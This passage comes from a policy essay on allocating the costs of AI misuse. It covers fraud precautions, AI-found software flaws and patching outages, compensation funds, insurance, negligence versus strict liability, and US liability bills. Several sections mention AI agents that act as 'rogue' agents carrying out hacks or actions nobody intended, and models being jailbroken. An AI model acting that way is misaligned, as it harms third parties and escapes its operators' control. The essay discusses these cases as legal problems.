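More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later than those who hadn't. People who finish such sessions may be more careful to begin with, but finishing a non-interactive page brought no similar benefit, which suggests that the interactive material taught employees something.

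*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is more encouraging, reporting a 52% fall in susceptibility after six to eight months of continuous training. But it compares failure rates at different times, and rates can fall simply because the later emails are less convincing. Ho and colleagues' smaller estimate is more credible because their study had a control group.

Training that makes employees less likely to click on phishing emails may still not protect an organisation, because an attacker often needs only one click. If 20 employees receive an email and each has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 88%. If training cuts each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance of at least one click is still 82%. Requiring a second proof of identity at login is probably a better use of the money, since it can make a stolen password useless.

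### Small costs for millions of people

The cost of even a one-minute precaution adds up, because everyone at risk has to take it, including the great majority whom no one would have defrauded. The United States has roughly 130 million households. If each spends a minute agreeing on a password, and time is worth $24 an hour, the total cost is $52 million, about 6% of the $893 million in AI-related losses that the FBI counted for 2025. A password lasts for years, so it could pay for itself by preventing about 1% of such losses a year for six years.

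Constant vigilance is much more expensive. If each household spent five minutes a month checking suspicious calls and messages, the cost would be $3.1 billion a year, more than three times the reported AI-related losses. The checks might still be worthwhile, because they would also catch some ordinary fraud and because many victims never report their losses. But precautions that people take once, or that happen automatically, such as software updates, have a clear advantage.

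### Attackers who move to another victim

A household's precaution may also send the attacker to someone else. In the voice-clone example, if neither company acts, calling back costs a household $2 a year and saves it $3. If half of the defeated callers go on to rob another family, society saves only $1.50, which is less than the precaution costs. The household would still call back, because another family bears the diverted loss. In general, if a precaution costs *c*, saves its user *b* and diverts a share *d* of the harm, the user gains when *b* > *c*, but society gains only when

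(1 − *d*)*b* > *c*

A precaution is most likely to divert attackers to other targets when it is visible in advance. A thief who sees a steering lock tries the next car, and a hacker can often tell which servers run outdated software and ignore the rest.

A telephone fraudster, however, can't see which families will call back to check, so he wastes time on them. Suppose each attempt costs him $100 in time and expenses and, when no one calls back, one in 40 succeeds and brings in $5,000, an average of $125 an attempt. If more than 20% of households call back, his average takings fall below $100 and he has no reason to keep trying. Those households then protect their neighbours as well as themselves. People therefore tend to spend too much on visible precautions and too little on hidden ones, though how often AI-assisted fraudsters move on to other targets is an open question.

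### Harms that victims can hardly prevent

Someone who wants to make a sexualised image of a woman needs only an ordinary photograph of her. Calling back or recognising the image as fake would not protect her. Her main precaution is to keep photographs of herself off the internet, but friends, schools and employers post pictures too, and old copies remain.

Withdrawing photographs is also expensive. Suppose 10 million people remove their photographs, each giving up something worth $20 a year, and one in 1,000 would otherwise have become a target. Even if withdrawal always worked, it would cost $20,000 for each person it protected. An estate agent or a politician would lose far more than $20. It would probably be much cheaper for developers to refuse to make such images.

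Withholding voice recordings is somewhat easier, since most people can use a standard voicemail greeting with little inconvenience. But anyone who answers a call from a stranger may supply the few seconds of speech needed to clone their voice.

### Early access for defenders

Organisations have more options than households because they can often repair the weakness an attacker would exploit. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave some of them early access to Claude Mythos Preview to help them do this. In May, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier model. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker broke into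 a customer's email and made fake phone calls.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join Project Glasswing. By October, the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Early access in effect subsidises potential victims' precautions, and fixing widely used software also protects people outside the project. But someone still has to fix each flaw before its discovery protects anyone.

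### The cost of patching

Much important software is open source, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic said in May that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. If a patch takes 20 hours of work at $100 an hour, fixing all 530 would cost about $1 million. That is a small sum for a large AI company but a heavy burden for volunteers. Anthropic has formed a partnership to help maintainers deal with the reports.

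Companies repairing their own code can work faster. Anthropic reports that business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to judge its results. The proportion fixed has since risen but remains low. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them, or 6%, according to figures quoted by the software security site Openwall (2026). By late November, they had patched 629 of 5,087, or 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

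*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a different count, reporting only 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, most of which Anthropic hadn't yet made public. It also reports that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Sorting through reports like these takes time that maintainers could spend on repairs.

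Once a patch is written, organisations still have to pay to test and install it. If 100,000 organisations each spend $200 doing so, they spend $20 million on a single patch. They can save money by starting with the flaws that attackers are most likely to use. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites VulnCheck's figure that attackers were known to have exploited only 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws made public in 2026. However, nobody knows in advance exactly which flaws attackers will exploit, and some of the others may have gone unused because organisations patched them.

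Installing a patch before fully testing it can cause an outage, but waiting for the tests leaves the flaw open to attack. Suppose full testing takes ten days, the daily chance of an attack through the flaw is 0.1%, and an attack would cost $5 million. Waiting then costs an expected $50,000. If skipping the tests adds a 2% chance of an outage costing $1 million, patching immediately costs an expected $20,000, so the organisation should patch immediately. If the daily chance of an attack is only 0.01%, waiting costs an expected $5,000, so it should finish testing first.

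### The November outages

A series of outages in November 2026 showed how expensive such failures can be, though it is unclear how many came from patching. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists problems at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was no indication that the latest outages were linked or that criminals had caused them.

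The evidence that patching caused outages is strongest for the NSA and the banks. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both linked outages to hurried repairs of flaws found by AI. The Straits Times says the causes of the outages as a whole remained unclear, but experts and officials thought patching was likely a major factor. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. That increase makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that a patch caused any particular failure.

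*Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes former security officials who warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime. *You do increase the risk of something going wrong* (Hale, 2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, expects more mass outages. If they are right, some of the burden of preventing AI-assisted hacking falls on people who can't reach their bank accounts for an afternoon, and neither AI companies nor software makers normally count that burden.

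### Screening and policing

Governments can pay for or require defences that protect everyone. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order against the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and toxins, and verify who the customer is. Like calling back, this screening works no matter which AI model an attacker used, or whether they used one at all.

Suppose screening costs $5 per DNA order and a country's suppliers fill a million orders a year, for a total of $5 million. If an attack would do $10 billion of harm, screening is worthwhile if it lowers the annual chance of an attack by more than 1 in 2,000. But a supplier that screens on its own bears the cost and may lose impatient customers, while most of the benefit goes to the public. An attacker could also look for a supplier that doesn't screen, or split an order among several. A legal duty on all suppliers, with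 shared records of suspicious orders, would therefore achieve more than voluntary screening, though it wouldn't stop someone who has their own DNA-making machine.

The police can stop a misuser from using any tool by arresting him. If an investigation costs $50,000, the Del Mastros' loss of $5,400 doesn't justify it on financial grounds. But if the same gang takes $5,000 from each of 200 families a year, it steals $1 million, and the investigation looks cheap. Combining complaints from many police forces helps identify such gangs. Arrests achieve less if the gang is abroad or if another quickly takes its place.

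### Compensation funds

A compensation fund can pay victims who can't identify the person who misused AI against them or which tool that person used. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes two American precedents while discussing harms done by AI agents. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s without requiring victims to prove fault. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays when the responsible company can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the company.

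For misuse, the fund would need a rule about which victims qualify. Deborah Del Mastro could show what she paid but not that the caller had used AI. A fund that required proof of AI use would exclude her, while one that covered all telephone fraud would charge AI companies for scams that did not involve AI. Using tax money to compensate victims of both kinds of scam would avoid this problem, but AI companies would then have less reason to prevent misuse.

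Haykel warns that there is little data for setting contributions, that the safest companies might stay out of a voluntary fund, and that a fund could make companies less careful. The last problem can be serious even if membership is compulsory. Suppose ten companies share the fund's claims equally, and one of them could spend $1 million on a check that would prevent $4 million in claims. That company would save only $400,000 in contributions, so it would skip the check. Charging each company according to its safeguards would help, and so would recovering money from careless companies, as the oil spill fund does. Neither would be easy to apply to an open-weight developer that has few assets or is based abroad.

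### Harm larger than a developer's assets

Some misuse could do more harm than even a large developer could pay for. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets, and each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that someone uses its model to do $100 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $30 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $50 million of expected harm a year. But the developer can't lose more than $20 billion, so the safeguard would save it only $10 million a year, and the developer would leave it out. If the harm occurred, victims or taxpayers would bear the other $80 billion.

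The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators must carry insurance, the industry shares losses above that insurance, and the law limits total liability. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a comparable system for AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit well above what a developer could pay by itself. They would have to buy insurance, and nobody else would be liable.

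The table shows the example with compulsory insurance, assuming that insurers know the risk, charge exactly the expected loss and reduce the premium if the developer adopts the safeguard.

| Rule | Developer's yearly saving from the safeguard | Does it adopt it? | Harm left to victims or the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability without insurance | $10m | No | $80bn |
| Insurance up to $80bn | $40m | Yes | $20bn |
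| Insurance up to $100bn | $50m | Yes | $0 |

Trout gives two other reasons to make insurance compulsory. The developers that move fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the risk, and through the premium they would see an insurer's estimate every year. Insurers may also improve safety directly. Nuclear insurers inspect plants, and the industry's own safety institute once helped to force out a utility's executives by telling the board and the regulator that the executives had ignored warnings.

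Trout concedes that insurers would have little data on rare catastrophes and expects them to model the causes instead, as nuclear insurers do. This is harder when the cause is a person who adapts to safeguards. If insurers set premiums too low, developers will be careless, and if they set them too high, a small developer may have to give up a useful model. Trout also expects insurers to pool their capacity, which would help them share research but leave little competition on price. He suggests regulating premiums or letting developers insure one another.

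Making only the developer liable would simplify lawsuits and insurance, but a separate deployer would have no reason of its own to vet customers, as in the voice-clone example. Nuclear power avoids this problem because the insured operator runs the plant. An AI developer's insurer could require the developer to supply only careful deployers, but that would depend on whether the insurer could check them.

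Trout accepts that the government would have to cover risks that private insurers can't. In the example with an $80 billion limit, the government's share has an expected cost of $10 million a year if the developer adopts the safeguard and $20 million if it doesn't. Charging the developer those amounts for the government's guarantee would spare taxpayers the expected cost and strengthen the incentive to adopt the safeguard.

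Open-weight models would be particularly difficult to insure. An insurer can inspect a nuclear plant every year and raise the premium if its safety gets worse, but it would have to estimate the harm from all future uses of an open-weight model before release.

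## Negligence, strict liability or immunity for developers

Trout's insurance plan would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Most misuse does far less harm, and scholars disagree about which rule should apply to it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, favours strict liability for the most advanced AI. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, and the policy writer Dean Ball would protect developers from lawsuits over misuse if they pass regular safety audits. American courts apply negligence by default, so Weil's and Ball's proposals would require changing the law.

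### How a court would judge a missing safeguard

Suppose a fraud victim sues a voice-cloning company for leaving out a consent check. According to *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024), she would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. As in product liability, courts often dismiss claims for purely financial losses, though a minority of courts allow such claims when they can limit who may sue.

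A voice-cloning company might argue that it couldn't have foreseen a fraud committed with its product. Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as foreseeable, and that the exact way an injury happens doesn't matter if its general nature was foreseeable. Impersonation is one of the most foreseeable misuses of a voice cloner. A developer has a better argument if someone retrained its open-weight model until it behaved very differently.

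Courts usually judge negligence by what a reasonably prudent company in the same position would do. A company can't excuse itself because it didn't know about a common technique, or because its whole industry is careless. But courts wouldn't expect it to adopt new research that few others use yet. A new kind of classifier could therefore be optional when researchers first describe it and part of due care a few years later.

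Choi thinks "customary care", the standard for doctors and lawyers, may suit AI better because AI methods change quickly and experts haven't settled on one approach. This standard protects anyone who follows an established practice, even if other experts disagree with it. It is poorly suited to misuse, though. Doctors' customs develop partly because patients want safe treatment, but victims of voice-cloning fraud are rarely the cloning company's customers. If most voice-cloning companies skip consent checks, the reason may only be that the harm falls on strangers.

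In a negligence suit, the victim would normally name a precaution that the company failed to take, and the court would weigh the cost of that precaution against the harm it would have prevented, as in the Hand formula. A court that counted only the company's own costs could require a filter that burdens honest users more than the fraud it prevents would have harmed victims.

A judge can also end the case earlier by ruling that the company owed no duty. Choi explains that people generally have no duty to stop others from doing harm unless they made the danger worse or had a special relationship such as custody. Ramakrishnan gives the example of car dealers, who courts have said needn't check that their customers have valid licences. After such a ruling, no jury considers the missing safeguard, so negligence law can give an industry near-immunity from a whole category of claims.

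### The argument for strict liability

A court can judge only the precautions it knows about. Developers make thousands of choices about data, testing and monitoring, and a victim's lawyer will discover few of them. A strictly liable developer pays for the harm whether or not the court learns of these choices, so it has a reason to take useful precautions that no lawyer would think of. Choi agrees that this works when the developer knows how to reduce the harm cheaply. When the developer doesn't know how, he says, strict liability is only a deterrent, though that may be what people want if they think AI isn't ready for public release.

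A formal model in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* supports the point about hidden precautions. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) ask whether an AI's developer or its operator should pay when the AI's mistakes hurt a third party. The operator might be a doctor who asks the AI whether to perform surgery. With probability ρ the AI is reliable and gives the right answer. Otherwise its answer is right half the time, so its overall chance of being right is (1 + ρ)/2. The developer can spend money to raise ρ, but nobody else can see how much it spends. The doctor can pay to check the answer, though the check doesn't always work.

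Making a doctor who uses AI liable gives her the right incentives to check the AI and choose the treatment, but gives the developer no reason to improve accuracy. Making the developer liable does the reverse. De Chiara and colleagues find that holding the operator (here, the doctor) liable is better only if it gets the operator to check the AI and checking is important enough.

The best rule can therefore change as AI improves. Suppose surgery would harm one patient in five. A favourable answer from the AI lowers that risk to about 8% if ρ is 50%, and to about 3% if ρ is 80%. A doctor's check therefore prevents less harm when the AI is more accurate. Once checking is no longer worthwhile, the developer should be liable. But an improvement can cause harm if it leads doctors to stop checking too soon.

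Hay and Spier concluded that users who can pay in full for the harm they cause should be the only ones liable, but they assumed that buyers can see how safe a product is. De Chiara and colleagues drop that assumption. Dropping it seems right for AI, because a deployer can't easily tell which of two models is harder to jailbreak and so may not reward the developer that spent more on safeguards.

The rest of the model doesn't apply to misuse, because it concerns AI error rather than malice. The doctor in the model wants to avoid hurting anyone, whereas a fraudster who checks the AI's work does so to make the fraud succeed.

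### The decision to release a model

Weil also argues that negligence law can't cover the decision to release a model. In passages that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil says that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", so a court can't name any reasonable precaution the developer should have taken. Strict liability would make the developer weigh the risk of those failures before release.

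Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find the release itself careless. Pennsylvania's supreme court said in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case, Lord Reid wrote that people shouldn't play cricket at all on a ground where the game creates a substantial risk. Courts don't question some choices, such as a truck driver's decision to take a longer route because it is prettier. But Ramakrishnan thinks this tolerance comes from social norms about driving, which don't extend to releasing a dangerous AI system. Juries are also usually told only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done.

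This reply is persuasive about models that nobody should have released. It is weaker for a model that is useful to most people but that a few could use to do harm, because hardly any general-purpose model is too harmful for anyone to use. Courts would probably leave the difficult decisions to the developer, including most decisions to release open weights, which the developer can't reverse. Weil's argument therefore still has some force for those decisions, but less for misuse of hosted models, where a victim can usually name a precaution the developer could have taken, such as refusing the request or closing the account.

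Weil also complains that victims will struggle to prove that a missing test or safeguard would have prevented the harm. Courts have relaxed that requirement before, sometimes considerably. Ramakrishnan describes a 1962 case about a sailor who fell overboard. The crew didn't notice he was missing until more than five hours after anyone had last seen him, and the captain didn't turn back. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court still awarded full damages. Strict liability would remove that burden, but victims would still have to show which model the misuser had used.

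### Benefits that developers don't capture

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because of externalised benefits, the gains from a product that go to neither its maker nor its buyers. A strictly liable developer would pay for all the harm caused by misuse of its model but receive only part of the model's value to society, so it would hold back features that do more good than harm.

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Another makes sending emails so efficient that a criminal spreads malware to many more computers. He thinks it implausible that the developer should pay in either case merely for releasing the model. The harms would also be hard to insure, because nobody can list all the ways to misuse a general-purpose model.

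Suppose a volunteer who maintains free software asks a model to look for flaws in it. The answer is worth 50 cents to her and $5 to the people who use her software. A few similar requests come from attackers, so answering these requests causes an average of $1 in harm per request. The model's developer should answer, because the total benefit of $5.50 exceeds the average harm. If the developer were strictly liable, it would need to charge at least $1 to cover that harm, which she wouldn't pay. Under negligence, it would owe nothing because answering is reasonable, so it could afford to help her.

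The objection depends on who receives the benefit. If the answer were worth the whole $5.50 to the volunteer herself, she would pay the extra dollar and strict liability would do no damage. The objection is therefore strong for open-weight models and security research, and weaker for voice cloning, where paying customers get most of the benefit. But with subscriptions, a company that charges everyone a flat fee may refuse a risky request even when the user would have paid more for it.

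One response is that a business that can't pay for the harm it does should close, as English judges were already saying about dangerous machines in 1880. Ramakrishnan answers that liability has probably reduced the supply of some very useful products, such as vaccines, or driven them off the market. Liability would also distort smaller decisions. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used information about safe doses of a medicine to harm himself, it would restrict its model so much that everyone else got too little information.

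Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy wouldn't change what a model refuses. In the example, a $1 billion grant would leave the developer with the same reason to turn the volunteer away. A payment of 50 cents per answer would work, but the government would have to value every kind of request. This objection is convincing. A court applying negligence also has to value benefits, but only in the disputes that reach it.

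A narrower proposal would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. An AI that can attack a power grid by itself presumably qualifies, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in complicated code, or in simple code, does. He says the only sensible way to decide is to compare each capability's risks with the reasons for releasing it, as courts already do under negligence. Under the current summary of tort law that many American courts follow, an activity in common use can't count as abnormally dangerous, and these capabilities are spreading.

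He also thinks that, once many models can help attackers, releasing another one openly could help defenders more than attackers. Strict liability would make its developer pay for the attacks without crediting it for the defence. These are good reasons for judges not to invent such a category, but weaker reasons for a legislature not to create one, since legislatures often make imprecise rules and one confined to biological weapons would affect few everyday requests.

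Ramakrishnan is more open to a nearly strict rule for malfunctions. If a chatbot urges someone to kill himself, that is strong evidence that its developer was careless. Misuse is much weaker evidence, because even a careful company's model can be jailbroken.

### When the developer could go bankrupt

Ramakrishnan also applies Shavell's point about injurers with limited assets to developers, arguing that negligence can give them better incentives when misuse could do more harm than they can pay for. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among three safety programmes for a model that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. In the table, the cost to society is the programme's cost plus the expected harm. The cost to a liable developer is the programme's cost plus the expected loss of its assets.

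| Programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to society | Cost to a liable developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2.01bn | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1.05bn | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $0.4bn | $205m |

A strictly liable developer would choose the basic programme, which costs it the least. Under negligence, if courts regard the advanced programme as due care, a developer that spends $50 million on it owes nothing after a catastrophe. The developer would therefore choose the advanced programme, since that leaves it better off than the basic one.

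Ramakrishnan says that negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but his figures don't support this. The programme would cost the developer $200 million, while doing nothing would cost it at most $100 million, so the threat of damages could not make the programme worthwhile, whatever standard the court set. If the court required the comprehensive programme because it was best for society, the developer would adopt only the basic one. The court would do better to require the advanced one. It would take regulation or compulsory insurance to get the developer to adopt the comprehensive programme.

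### Testing and disclosure

Liability can also discourage companies from finding out how dangerous their products are. A company that tests its model for misuse can cite the tests as proof of care. But the results may also help a victim prove that the model caused her injury and that the company knew about the risk, and that knowledge can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Ramakrishnan warns that a self-interested company may therefore prefer not to test, or not to publish the results.

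Suppose a developer discovers a weakness that will cause $20 million of harm before the developer can fix it. If it keeps quiet, victims have a 10% chance of proving their claims, so it expects to pay $2 million. If it publishes, their chance rises to 50% and it expects to pay $10 million, but other developers can fix the same weakness and prevent $30 million of harm. Publishing is better for society, but it raises the developer's expected liability by $8 million.

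Under strict liability, developers would still have a reason to avoid learning about their models' dangers. Victims would no longer need to prove carelessness, but juries could still award more in damages against a company that had known about the danger. Evidence that a model can cause harm would also become more damaging to the company holding it, because causation would be most of what victims still had to prove.

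Negligence has a partial advantage because it gives victims' lawyers a reason to seek internal documents. In lawsuits over suicides, for example, families allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week. Those cases concern a chatbot's behavior rather than misuse, but lawyers could look for similar evidence in a misuse case. The advantage is only partial because lawyers can't find the results of tests that a company decided not to run.

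Ramakrishnan concludes that liability isn't enough and that the government or independent experts should check developers' work in advance. Some legislation already takes steps in that direction. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they guard against catastrophic misuse. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would go further. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, or face penalties. A duty to report prevents developers from lawfully withholding the problems it covers, but it doesn't give them a reason to search for problems more thoroughly than the law requires.

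### A safe harbour for certified developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes replacing most lawsuits over misuse with audits. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw this immunity, and the commission could revoke the body's licence.

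Ball's main premise is that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. A fraud victim can't sue the telephone company just because the criminal used a telephone, and Ball thinks AI developers should have similar protection, since their products will underlie almost everything people do. He imagines a world of apes in which someone sells spring water that gives drinkers human intelligence. If the seller had to pay for everything the drinkers did, the business would quickly end.

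The example is a good objection to strict liability but a poor one to negligence, because under a negligence rule the seller would pay only for harm that a reasonable precaution could have prevented, such as refusing a customer who announced that he was planning a murder. The telephone comparison is weak for a similar reason. A telephone company only carries a cloned voice, whereas a hosted AI service produces it and can ask for consent first. Ball himself notes that platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, so their immunity came with other controls.

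Ball also fears that negligence would amount to strict liability for open-weight models, because a developer can always control a closed model more tightly. He would be right if courts required the safest possible form of release, but courts are supposed to weigh the benefits of open release too, so a developer with good reasons for choosing it is not necessarily negligent.

Ball's practical objections are better. He argues that juries with no expertise would set the first standards, in whatever order cases arrived, and that victims would sue the richest company. His example is Manus, an AI agent built by a Chinese start-up on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If someone used it to cause harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target in an American court, however little it had contributed. A careful developer might win such a case and still spend a great deal on lawyers. Ball also cites an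 estimate that 85% of the money in the federal vaccine compensation programme reaches victims, compared with about half in lawsuits. That is a reason to create a compensation fund, but his safe harbour would pay victims nothing.

In the first example of a voice-cloning service, a certified standard that included the consent check would have the same result as negligence. The service would run the check, the total cost would be $400,000, and victims would bear the remaining $200,000 of harm. If the standard left the check out, victims would bear $500,000 and no jury could correct the mistake. Whether the safe harbour is a good idea therefore depends mostly on who writes the standard.

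*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an earlier Hyperdimensional essay by Ball, suggested that companies might write their own best practices and gain protection by following them. In the comments, Ball added that random judges and juries shouldn't decide highly technical matters, and he pointed to research that casts serious doubt on whether liability gets companies to take precautions. A reader replied that a company can already cite industry standards as evidence of care, and that juries are rightly free to disagree. Under Ball's version the standards would be conclusive, even though their writers had a financial interest in keeping them low. The reader expected the standards to become a rubber stamp, but thought a scheme with public oversight looked much better.

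The later proposal answers much of this objection by requiring the private bodies to be independent and putting a public commission above them. Many developers might still choose the most lenient body. Ball expects them to avoid bodies with a reputation for laxity, because if the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer it certified loses protection. That threat may not be very believable, since revoking a popular body's licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, and a commission might hesitate to do that over one company's failure.

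### A presumption that the user is liable

The venture capital firm a16z proposes protecting developers without requiring certification. It has a financial interest in this because it invests in AI start-ups that victims might sue, although it argues that its funds last 10 to 20 years and would suffer if unsafe products turned the public against AI. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* recommends presuming that users are liable for whatever they prompt a model to produce. A victim could overcome this presumption if the developer was clearly responsible, for example because it designed the product for wrongdoing. The firm also favours caps on damages, a time limit on claims after a product's launch and more money for law enforcement.

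The paper rejects the idea that developers should pay because they are the least-cost avoiders. It argues that developers can often reduce misuse only by refusing whole categories of requests or giving blander answers, which makes their products less useful. This is a fair point about the drawbacks of safeguards, but it doesn't count against the principle, because lost usefulness is itself a precaution cost. A developer whose only safeguard destroys more value than it saves isn't the least-cost avoider.

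The presumption would do little for a victim who can't find the user. In the Martinez case, it would assign the loss to the caller, who already bears it in theory. a16z wants developers to be able to use the presumption to get cases dismissed early. That would protect a small company from a weak claim, but it could also end a strong claim before the victim had seen the logs that would support it.

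The firm's proposal on disclosure is better. It suggests that a developer that promptly reports a failure to a federal agency should receive protection for the report, as companies do when they report cyberattacks. If the protection only kept the report out of court, victims could still sue using other evidence. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from the news page of the software vendor Emergent, describes a related proposal by a White House body, which urges agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents.

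### Bills on misuse and on rogue agents

Many American liability proposals from 2026 respond to AI agents that act in ways nobody intended. A rule for those cases won't necessarily help someone defrauded by a human criminal.

Some broader bills could cover misuse. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would make developers liable for defective design, failure to warn and breach of warranty, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. A fraud victim could argue that a voice-cloning tool without a consent check is defectively designed. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Since much misuse is foreseeable, that duty would probably cover it. Minnesota's ban on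 nudification tools is narrower but already in force.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that seems to fall between the two groups. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* says the senators want liability to cover misuse as well as attacks by rogue agents. Criminal penalties would go far beyond what Weil's argument requires, since strict liability in tort only makes a company pay for harm.

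Other proposals concern a model's own actions. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties harmed by AI agents to sue the developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Neither appears to target cases where a model does exactly what a fraudster asks.

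The Trump administration also favours using liability to enforce AI safety. It prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts say existing law may not cover rogue agents (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Hawley wants new regulation as well as liability, which puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

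At least one bill, the RISE Act of 2025 (text on congress.wiki), would reduce developers' liability, but for errors rather than misuse. It would protect them from some claims over mistakes that arise when professionals such as doctors use AI in their work, but not from claims based on fraud or knowing misrepresentation by the developer. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, shifting liability to professionals in this way makes sense only if it gets them to check the AI.

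Senators were also discussing a duty of care that regulators would enforce. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) says the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Because the government could act before anyone was hurt, it would not have to trace an injury to one model. But *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) says the draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on the bill's wording, this could replace state protections against everyday misuse with a federal duty aimed at catastrophes.

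## Dividing one loss among several parties

A jury may find that a fraud victim, a deployer and a user were all careless. The court must then decide who pays how much, and the rule it chooses can affect the victim's compensation more than the jury's findings do.

### The rules of apportionment

Under contributory negligence, a victim who was even slightly at fault recovers nothing. Comparative negligence instead reduces the award in proportion to the victim's share of the fault. Many American states combine the two rules, reducing the award in this way but denying recovery once the victim's share reaches about half.

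Courts need another rule when there is more than one defendant. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any defendant at fault. A defendant that pays more than its share can then claim the excess from the others, a claim lawyers call contribution. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with most of the fault.

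Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a jury assigns 10% of the fault to her, 20% to the deployer and 70% to a user who has no money. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used these figures to teach mock jurors the rules for dividing a loss. They also describe courts and statutes that divide a missing party's share among the others, usually in proportion to their fault. In this example, the victim would bear a third of the user's $70,000 and the deployer two-thirds.

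| Rule | Deployer pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $100,000 |
| Several liability | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Joint and several, only at 51% fault or more | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Missing share divided in proportion | $66,667 | $33,333 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $10,000 |

All the rows except the first use comparative negligence. If the user had money, the deployer could pay the $90,000 and recover $70,000 through contribution, so it would end up paying $20,000 under any of the last four rules. The choice among those rules matters mainly when someone can't pay, as with judgment-proof misusers.

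### Effects on each party's incentives

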